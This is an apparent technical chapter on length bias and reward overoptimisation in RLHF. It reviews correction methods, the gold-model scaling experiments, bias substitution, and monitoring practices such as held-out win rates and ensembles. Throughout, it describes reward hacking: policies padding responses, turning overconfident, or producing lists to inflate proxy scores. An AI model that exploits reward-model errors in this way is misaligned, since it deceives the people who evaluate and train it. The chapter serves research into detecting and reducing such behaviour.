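- Split the accuracy. Take labelled pairs and measure accuracy separately for those where the preferred response is longer and those where it is shorter. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found 80.7% and 56.9% for an ordinary reward model. Its overall accuracy of 70.1% hides the difference.
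- Rewrite the responses. Kim, Oh and Lee had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses at other lengths with the same content, and checked whether the reward model's choice flipped. They called a pair length-biased if more than half of the rewrites flipped it, and 47% of nearly 50,000 pairs met this test. They had selected pairs whose preferred response was clearly longer, so the share among ordinary pairs is probably lower.

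### How much of the reward gain was length

These tests all look at the reward model. Singhal and colleagues also examined what happened in training. They sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. The gain within bins is

G = Σ w_b · (after_b − before_b)

where before_b and after_b are the average rewards in bin b and w_b is the share of all responses that fall in it. Suppose short responses average 0 and long ones average 1, both before and after training, while the share of long responses rises from 20% to 90%. The average reward rises by 0.7, but G is zero, because responses of any given length are no better than before.

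| Dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after | Total reward gain | Gain within bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

Only 2% of the gain on WebGPT remained within bins, but that figure is somewhat unreliable because responses had grown so much that few bins contained examples from both before and after. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and 0.03 of the total gain of 0.20, or 15%, remained within bins. The share was higher on Stack, perhaps because its responses were already near the length limit.

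The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that only counts tokens:

R = 1 − |length / target − 1|

For WebGPT, the target length was 156 tokens. LLM judges preferred the policy trained toward that length over the starting policy 56% of the time, and they preferred the policy trained on the learned reward model over the starting policy 58% of the time. The corresponding figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. With 500 prompts, these differences of one or two points between the trained policies are too small to be meaningful.

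The judges' preference for long answers can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the formula wrote only 118 tokens on average. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting policy gave 141 tokens but won just 48% of comparisons, and training on the formula without a KL penalty gave 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding and so forces the policy to become more descriptive to reach the target.

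These experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and reward models that were often weak, with an accuracy of 61.5% on WebGPT, so we can infer little about current systems from the results. But comparing a learned reward with a token count is still useful, because a learned reward that can't beat the count isn't worth training.

### Charging for each token

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per token:

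r′ = r − α · length

Subtracting 0.05 per word changes the invented scores for the Berlin Wall responses to 0.80 for A (short and correct), 0.35 for B (padded), 0.20 for C (the wrong year) and −0.05 for D (hedged and correct). The penalty moves the short answer above the padded one, as intended. But C and D were tied before, and the wrong answer now scores higher because D's hedge adds seven words.

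The right value of α depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between reward models. Singhal and colleagues therefore tied the penalty to the spread of recent rewards, but training still failed on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty shortened responses from 94 tokens to 72, and the policy trained with it won only 44% of comparisons against the policy trained without it. Li, Cheng and colleagues tried a fixed penalty of 0.001 on two base models. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks fell from 62.8% to 61.4% for one model and rose from 55.7% to 56.5% for the other.

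### Balancing the preference data

Another approach is to change the data so that length no longer predicts the label. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer response won as often as it lost at each difference:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
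| Correlation with length, all data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

Balancing removed the correlation on two datasets, but accuracy fell on all three, and on WebGPT the reward model was barely better than chance. Accuracy fell partly because the reward model could no longer use length as a shortcut, since always picking the longer response is right more than half the time. Having less data may also have contributed. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy, but on RLCD it won only 44%.

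Adding data worked better than discarding it. The team paired rejected responses with responses to unrelated prompts, labelling the unrelated ones as worse. These pairs are unrelated to length, but they train the reward model to consider relevance to the prompt. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly on all three datasets, and the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43.

### Separate outputs for length and quality

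Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two output layers that read the same internal state. One returns a quality score q and the other a length score l. They train the sum on preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss,

−log σ(q₊ + l₊ − q₋ − l₋)

and add a second term,

|ρ(q, length)| − ρ(l, length)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation over a batch. This term is smallest when q has no correlation with length and l has a perfect one. The length score can then absorb the part of the labels that length explains. Reinforcement learning uses only q and discards l.

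LLM judges may favour longer answers, so *ODIN* compares policies at equal length. The researchers trained many policies with different settings, plotted each one's win rate against its average length, and compared the best win rates at each length. ODIN's method did better than the ordinary reward model with a per-token penalty.

Discarding l assumes that length never matters. Bu and colleagues keep it and let the prompt decide how much it counts:

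score = q + w(x) · l

where w(x) is a weight that a third output layer computes from the prompt alone. They compared this with balanced data and their own run of ODIN on WebGPT. They also sorted the test pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral ones. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained policy to one trained with the uncorrected reward model, and how often the reverse:

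| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, length-neutral | Errors, length-sensitive | Wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64% | 19% | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37% | 44% | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39% | 45% | 28% / 31% |
| Prompt-dependent weight | 63.2% | −0.02 | 47% | 30% | 37% / 28% |

Balancing and ODIN both overcorrected, reducing errors on one kind of pair but more than doubling them on the other. The policy trained on balanced data wrote 125 tokens on average, compared with 198 for the starting policy. The prompt-dependent weight avoided most of this damage but improved accuracy over the uncorrected model by only one point.

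The evidence that the weight responds to what users want is weaker than the table suggests. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses, not by reading the prompts, so a pair could count as length-sensitive just because padding impressed a labeller.

### Fitting the length effect and subtracting it

A per-token penalty assumes that each extra token adds the same amount to the reward, and ODIN's correlation term measures only linear relationships. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption by training a small network f to predict the reward from length alone. The reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A constant penalty per token would therefore be too small for short responses or too large for long ones.

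Their correction alternates between two steps. For eight training steps, f learns to follow the reward model's scores as closely as it can. For the next eight, the reward model learns from preference pairs with the loss

Bradley-Terry loss + |ρ(r, f(length))|

so it has to predict the labels while making its scores hard to predict from length. These are the results with Qwen2.5-7B and conversations from Anthropic's dataset. The win rates compare each method's outputs with the starting policy's and include a correction for length:

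| Reward model | Accuracy, preferred longer | Accuracy, preferred shorter | Win rate, best-of-8 | Win rate, DPO | Tokens, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Per-token penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 62.2% | 174 |

The fitted curve comes closest to equal accuracy on the two kinds of pair and gives the best policies. Overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Zhao and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the loss of length as a shortcut, since the preferred response is longer in 58% of the test pairs. They also acknowledge that people may value detail, in which case zero correlation with length is the wrong target.

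#### Correcting the scores afterwards

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, avoid retraining altogether. They collect a large set of scored responses and estimate the average reward at each length with locally weighted regression, which fits a line around each point and gives nearby points more weight. The corrected score is

r′ = r − r̂(length)

where r̂(length) is the estimated average for responses of that length. The method needs no labels and processes 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor. It raised the scores of 33 reward models on the original RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points.

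The method assumes that responses of different lengths are equally good on average. If the longer responses in the dataset are better, the correction subtracts their advantage too. It also pools responses to different prompts, which can create a bias where none existed. Suppose one prompt has responses of 10 and 20 words that both score 1, and another has responses of 100 and 110 words that both score 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by about 0.022 per word. Subtracting that line takes about 0.22 points more from the longer response to each prompt, so the shorter one now scores higher.

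Something like this seems to happen in practice. Lamparth and colleagues applied the correction to five reward models and used each to choose the best of several responses. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four of the recent reward models ended up with negative correlations, and for three of them the new correlation was stronger than the original. On grade-school maths, all five reward models ended up with positive correlations. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two, and one reward model's choices on maths became 3.6 points less accurate.

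ODIN and the fitted curve also compute their correlations over batches that mix prompts, so they may have the same weakness.

### Training on rewritten pairs

Kim, Oh and Lee used their rewrites for training as well as testing. When the reward model preferred a long response A to a short response B, but preferred B once A was shortened to B's length with its content intact, they took this as a sign that A had won because of its length. They added such pairs to the training data with B as the preferred response. They also added pairs of equally long responses in which one had worse content, for example because it left out details. This produced about 412,000 pairs.

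They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using the reward model before and after this correction. With the corrected model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and responses became 45% shorter. The policy trained with their own version of ODIN reached only 12.2%, below the starting policy's 17.0%.

The reward model improved much less. Its accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, where guessing gives 50%. On pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter response, it rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is still no better than guessing. The correction may be enough to stop a policy from padding its responses, but these results aren't good evidence that the reward model now measures quality. A reward model, not a person, also labelled the rewritten pairs by comparing responses at equal length, so its other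 mistakes carry over into the new data.

### When reward models penalise length

Developers of recent reward models have curated their data to avoid a preference for long responses, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues tested this on grade-school maths, where padding an answer doesn't change whether it is right. For each problem they took a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

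All five reward models failed this test. The old DeBERTa model performed at chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose the correct answer when it was long, so it was rewarding length. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the concise wrong answer when the correct one was padded.

Fein and colleagues corrected both biases with the method they used for hedging, which removes one direction from the reward model's internal state. For length, the direction is the average difference between long and concise correct answers to the same questions. Removing it narrowed the score gap between the two versions, whichever version the model had scored higher, and didn't reduce accuracy on concise answers. A per-token penalty, by contrast, would worsen the bias of a reward model that already penalises length. When Lamparth and colleagues tested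 the method with best-of-n, it improved the selected responses for four of the five reward models.

### Rescaling rewards within a group

Responses can also grow longer for reasons unrelated to the reward model. Policies trained on an answer check often write longer and longer reasoning, because more reasoning slightly raises the chance of a correct answer. Correcting a reward model can't help there, so *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduces group relative reward rescaling, which adjusts the reward during training and works with either a reward model or an answer check.

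They first explain why subtracting a length penalty goes wrong. Suppose an answer check gives the Berlin Wall responses 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the program subtracts 0.04 per word. The padded correct answer B falls to −0.32 and the wrong answer C only to −0.24, so C scores higher. If every response in a group is wrong, the shortest gets the highest reward, and the policy can improve its reward by ending its attempts sooner. In their experiments, subtraction reduced task performance at every penalty strength they tried. Some developers apply the penalty only to correct answers, but this works only if the reward is all or nothing.

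Li, Lou and colleagues multiply instead:

r′ = r · 1 / (1 + α · length / mean length)

where the mean is over the responses in the same GRPO group. With α = 0.33, the value they used for their main results, the Berlin Wall rewards are:

| Response | Words | Answer check | Rescaled reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, short | 4 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| B: correct, padded | 33 | 1 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
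| C: wrong year | 6 | 0 | 0 | −1.61 |
| D: correct, hedged | 11 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

A wrong answer gets nothing however short it is, and the order is now A, D, B, C. Comparing each response with the group's average also avoids a larger penalty on hard prompts, which need longer answers.

Multiplying rewards by a length factor requires rewards that are never negative. If two responses both have a raw score of −2, a factor of 0.9 gives the shorter one −1.8 and a factor of 0.5 gives the longer one −1.0, so the longer response would score higher. For chat, the team therefore used the probability of beating a baseline response as the reward, with the same formula as Preference As Reward.

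They chose α with a short trial run. A response with the highest reward in its group and average length should still have an advantage of at least zero, which requires

r_max / (1 + α) ≥ mean rescaled reward

They chose the largest α that met this condition in at least 99.9% of groups, leaving out groups in which every response had the maximum reward. With α = 1, responses became much shorter but the policy improved little.

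For the chat experiments they used Skywork's Llama-based reward model and two Qwen3 policies:

| Policy and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaled | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
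| Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaled | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of the 8-billion-parameter policy's responses on Arena-Hard, while rescaling kept them at 1,178 tokens and gave a slightly higher score. The smaller policy got worse on AlpacaEval with plain GRPO but improved with rescaling. Rescaling also raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 52.4% to 60.1%, while shortening its responses from 13,213 tokens to 7,923. Plain GRPO reached 57.1% with 11,079 tokens.

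Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on maths, where the newer models tended to penalise length. The chat runs used one of these five, and training on its scores made responses much longer. The direction of a length bias may therefore depend on the type of prompt, so it is worth measuring the bias on the prompts that training will use.

### Bias substitution

These results don't show what else changed when responses became shorter. A policy that can no longer gain reward by writing more may gain it by exploiting another bias. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

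They demonstrated it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and Skywork's Llama-based reward model. The reward was

r′ = r − λ · tokens / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran GRPO for 600 steps, four times at each setting. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the policy changed as follows:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
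| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the probability that a random correct answer came with higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The penalty shortened the responses, as intended, but the policy's stated confidence rose while it got far more facts wrong. With λ = 0, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success.

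A likely reason is that hedges add words, so the penalty discourages them. This reward model already gave hedged answers lower scores, so both parts of the reward discouraged hedging. In the Berlin Wall example, the per-word penalty similarly moved the wrong answer above the hedged correct one. It is less clear why accuracy fell by 15 points when responses lost only 34 tokens. The experiment shows that the penalty caused both changes, but not that overconfidence caused the errors.

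A length penalty could also plausibly encourage flattery, because disagreeing with someone tactfully takes longer. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose posters other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster were 125 characters shorter on average than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the post. In the GRPO experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

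#### Why a fixed test set can't reveal it

Most developers test a length-bias correction by scoring a fixed set of responses before and after applying it. But what a policy learns also depends on what it tends to write, which a fixed set of responses doesn't measure.

Suppose a corrected reward model gives long responses 1 point less than short ones that it used to score equally. Two starting policies each write long responses half the time, but the first policy's long responses are padded, while the second's contain justified hedges. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the best policy in both cases writes long responses only 27% of the time. The correction therefore reduces padding in the first case and honest statements of doubt in the second. Test scores can't reveal this difference, because the reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in both cases.

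Lamparth and colleagues proved a general version of this. They constructed four starting policies, and the same correction has a different outcome for each: it succeeds, succeeds but also shifts another bias, replaces one bias with another, or overcorrects and lowers the true reward. No score computed on the fixed test set can distinguish these outcomes, even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in it. Adding more examples or more kinds of bias doesn't help if the responses still don't come from the trained policy. The proof uses a simplified mathematical setting and shows only that a fixed test can fail in this way, not how often it does.

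#### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without replacing it or overcorrecting:

- For five methods, the true reward fell in at least one setting. These include the length corrections of Singhal, Bu and their colleagues, as well as those of Huang, Qiu and colleagues and of Fein and colleagues, whose failures appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues tested them again.
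- Twelve reported better responses after training or selection, but didn't report what happened to the full range of other biases.
- The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on the quality of the policy's outputs at all.

None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's own responses, although it is one of the features a length correction is most likely to change. Many of the 12 methods may well have worked, but their published results are also consistent with substitution.

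#### Checking the trained policy

The recommended check compares what the policy writes with and without the correction:

1. Run best-of-n or a short training run with the original reward, then again with the corrected one, keeping all other settings the same.
2. Measure correctness on the outputs of both runs, including open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones.
3. Measure length, stated confidence and sycophancy on the same outputs, and any other feature that the correction might affect.
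4. Compare the spread of the scores before and after the correction, since a different spread changes the effective strength of the KL penalty.
5. Repeat with a second starting policy from a different model family.

If correctness improves and no other bias changes, the correction has worked as far as these measurements show. If correctness falls and confidence rises, as in the TriviaQA experiment, the developer should weaken the correction or try a different one. Unmeasured features can still change, so reading a sample of outputs from both runs also helps.

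## When the score keeps rising and quality falls

During training, developers watch the average reward more often than any other number. It nearly always rises, but true quality tends to rise with it only for a while and then level off or fall.

### Why high scores contain errors

Suppose a score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent random error, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a program samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that response scores about 2.5 points above average, but only half of that margin comes from higher quality. The other half is error, because the highest-scoring response is usually both better than average and overrated.

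Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed quality and error:

expected quality = score · V_q / (V_q + V_e)

Quality and score are both measured relative to their averages, V_q is the variance of true quality, and V_e is the variance of the error. The noisier the reward model, the less of any gain in score reflects a gain in quality. But under this rule a higher score still means higher expected quality, so random error alone can't explain why quality eventually falls.

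Quality falls mainly because training moves the policy away from the responses the reward model learned from, which an earlier policy wrote. A feature that correlates with quality in ordinary responses may stop doing so in more extreme ones, as often happens with length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. That may do little harm while apologies are rare, but a policy trained on the score can end up apologising in every answer. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, but with a large n it selects rare, extreme responses, and the reward model was trained on few examples like them.

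### The gold-model experiments

Tracking how quality rises and then falls takes far more human judgements than most teams can afford, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. This 6-billion-parameter "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to score the policy's responses.

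They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gain in gold reward followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b · log d)

Here a sets how quickly quality improves at first and b how quickly the proxy's errors take over. Both depend on the reward model and on the method. The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, so it is easy to work out an example. With a = 1 and b = 0.4:

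| n | KL | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.31 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 0.00 |

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 1.25, or about 12 samples. At d = 2.5 it is back to zero, so a developer who samples 1,400 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one gets a response that is, on average, no better than a single random one. The proxy's score rises with each row of the table.

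With the same a and b, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = 4.5 (a KL of 20) and returns to zero at d = 12.2 (a KL of 148). The real coefficients differ between the two methods, but reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same effect, so a KL limit that works for best-of-n can't be carried over to a reinforcement learning run. The methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a slightly higher gold reward.

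The best-of-n formula passed a good test. The team chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They also varied the ingredients:

- Reward-model size. Proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger ones had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher.
- Preference data. More comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies barely beat chance. Going through the same data four times gave no improvement, while four times as much data gave a substantial one.
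- Policy size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better. Both peaked at almost the same KL.
- KL penalty. A penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, but at any given KL the gold reward was the same with or without it. In effect it was a form of early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

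Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisers with DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak KL constraints, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a formula with the same shape as the best-of-n one fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall in quality.

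A gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgment. If labellers choose responses that only look right, a policy can exploit those mistakes too, and these experiments don't measure that. Gao and colleagues add that their curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the score, which theirs could not.

### How much quality a dataset can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the attainable gain is roughly proportional to

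√min(log M, K)

The argument treats optimisation as choosing from a pile of responses:

1. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of m responses is about σ√(2 log m) better than average.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. If they reveal nothing about any other response, no method of training a reward model can do better than finding the best of those 2M.
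3. A KL budget of K allows about as much selection as choosing among eᴷ responses, which limits the gain to σ√(2K).

Whichever limit is lower applies. The KL budget should therefore grow with log M, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one may let the policy exploit the reward model's errors. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful budget by only about 2.3. Returns on data also diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%.

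The team tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this n, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so there are clearly diminishing returns, but this result doesn't settle whether the law needs the square root. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

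Unlike the 2022 results, the new curve runs smoothly down to 600 comparisons, with no sign of a threshold near 2,000. It describes only the height of the peak, whereas the 2022 formulas describe the decline that follows.

The theory's weakest assumption is that comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Reward models are useful because they generalise, and the full version of the law accounts for this only through a rough measure of how many responses suit more than one prompt. In the experiment, the team added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gains may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons.

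The rule for setting the KL budget also lacks a direct test. The search stopped at n = 8,192, a KL of about 8, which is below log 300,000 (12.6), so it would have missed any peak at a higher KL. The team did not use human labels or train a policy. Instead, they used best-of-n and reweighted the sampled responses to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty. The law is a good reason not to expect much from a bigger dataset alone, but a developer still has to measure where the peak is.

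### Watching a run

Since the training reward can't reveal its own errors, the developer needs a second measure:

1. Set aside up to 2,000 prompts that training never uses, including some written to provoke failures.
2. Choose an independent score, such as how often people prefer the policy's response to the starting policy's. A judge that shares neither training data nor a model family with the reward model is a cheaper substitute. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also recommends safety tests and calibration checks.
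3. Every few hundred steps, sample fresh responses and record the training reward, the independent score and the KL divergence.
4. Sample several responses to some of the prompts and measure how much they differ.
5. Save a checkpoint each time, and decide on a stopping rule before the run begins.

The second score has to be independent of the first. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) evaluated trained policies with a large reward model and with a prompted language model. The large reward model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models used to train the policies, and it gave more favorable results. Evaluation with the prompted language model, which was not trained on that data, showed more reward hacking.

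Averages can hide problems among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, therefore compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores on 2,000 unseen prompts every 300 steps. At high KL, the distributions moved apart in ways the averages didn't show. A simpler precaution is to read the responses with the highest training reward at each check.

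Diversity should be measured in more than one way. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, sampled 16 responses per prompt and measured how much they varied in word sequences and in meaning. In one comparison of trained policies, variety of wording went up slightly while variety of meaning went down. GRPO also has little to compare when a policy gives nearly the same answer every time.

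Growing disagreement between reward models is another warning sign that a developer can check without labels. Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of reward models rank five responses to each prompt during training. The rankings agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

The following run is invented, but its shape is typical. The KL column grows with the square of the number of steps, roughly as Gao and colleagues observed without a penalty:

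| Step | Training reward | Win rate against starting policy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 50% | 0 |
| 300 | 0.8 | 58% | 2 |
| 600 | 1.5 | 63% | 7 |
| 900 | 2.0 | 64% | 15 |
| 1,200 | 2.4 | 63% | 27 |
| 1,500 | 2.8 | 59% | 42 |
| 1,800 | 3.1 | 55% | 60 |

With 2,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the checkpoints at steps 600, 900 and 1,200 are effectively tied. A reasonable rule is to stop when the win rate is more than three points below its best at two checks in a row. Here, that happens at step 1,800. The developer should then go back to step 600, the tied checkpoint that has moved least from the starting policy. With only 500 prompts, the standard error doubles, and the same rule would sometimes stop a run whose quality had not fallen.

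Choosing the highest-scoring of several checkpoints partly selects for errors in the scores, just as best-of-n does. The final choice therefore needs a fresh set of prompts, preferably with human judgements.

How late a reward model's curve turns down is a useful but incomplete basis for choosing it. Kim and colleagues found that benchmarks that matched the degree of overoptimisation extremely closely were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance, so they recommend using the degree of overoptimisation as a tool and not as the goal.

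### Early stopping and its limits

Stopping early is the simplest defence, but it can't raise the policy's peak quality. The bounded rewards of Fu and colleagues didn't raise it either, though they gave developers more time to stop. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent the decline can also reduce quality. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop PPO from overoptimising a single reward model, and the resulting policy was significantly worse than one trained with a weaker penalty and a better reward.

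The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues for combining defences, because limiting optimisation doesn't fix an unreliable score, and a reshaped score still fails under enough optimisation. The remaining defences try to improve the score itself.

### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

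- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement

Suppose four of the models give a response 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and with λ = 0.5 the third method gives 2 − 0.5 · 4 = 0. If all five models give a second response 1.5, it scores 1.5 under every method. The mean therefore ranks the overrated response higher, while the two cautious methods rank it lower.

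The team used a gold model and deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong in some experiments. With best-of-n, compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious method overoptimised even at n = 12,500, but the mean did when labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single model needed, prevented it with no noticeable downside.

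Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They trained 25 reward models per task from five separately pretrained language models. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles work best when their members differ this much. On summaries, best-of-n beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members didn't.

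But the members also shared mistakes. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was summary quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was factual consistency. All the reward models favoured these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that adding members cancels their independent errors but leaves any bias they share.

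Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of five reward models can mislead, because each model's scores for a prompt have an arbitrary offset. The lowest score may come from the model with the lowest offset rather than the one that rates the response worst relative to other responses. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small multiple of (r₊ + r₋)² to the loss, which centres the scores of each pair of preferred and rejected responses near zero.

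### New comparisons on current outputs

Refreshing the reward model addresses drift directly. The developer collects comparisons between the current policy's responses, retrains the reward model on them and continues. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds gives

R = d(a − b · log d + b · log k)

With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4.5, the gain rises from 1.8 with one round to 4.3 with four. The prediction depends on a and b staying the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

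Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a gold model and a policy of 410 million parameters, collecting new comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each round. After one round, the gold reward fell below the starting policy's once KL passed about 200. After four rounds, the gold reward stayed positive even at high KL, but some overoptimisation remained and the gains flattened after the third round.

Fresh data helped even when the team threw away the older comparisons, so the benefit didn't come only from having more data. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better still. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, though larger reward models narrowed the gap to pooling.

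The starting point of each round also mattered, and returning to the initial policy was the most reliable choice. When the team continued from the latest policy, that policy's responses had become less varied, and it never recovered from overoptimising in the second round. A developer who notices the decline late should therefore go back to an earlier checkpoint rather than rely on a new reward model to repair the policy.

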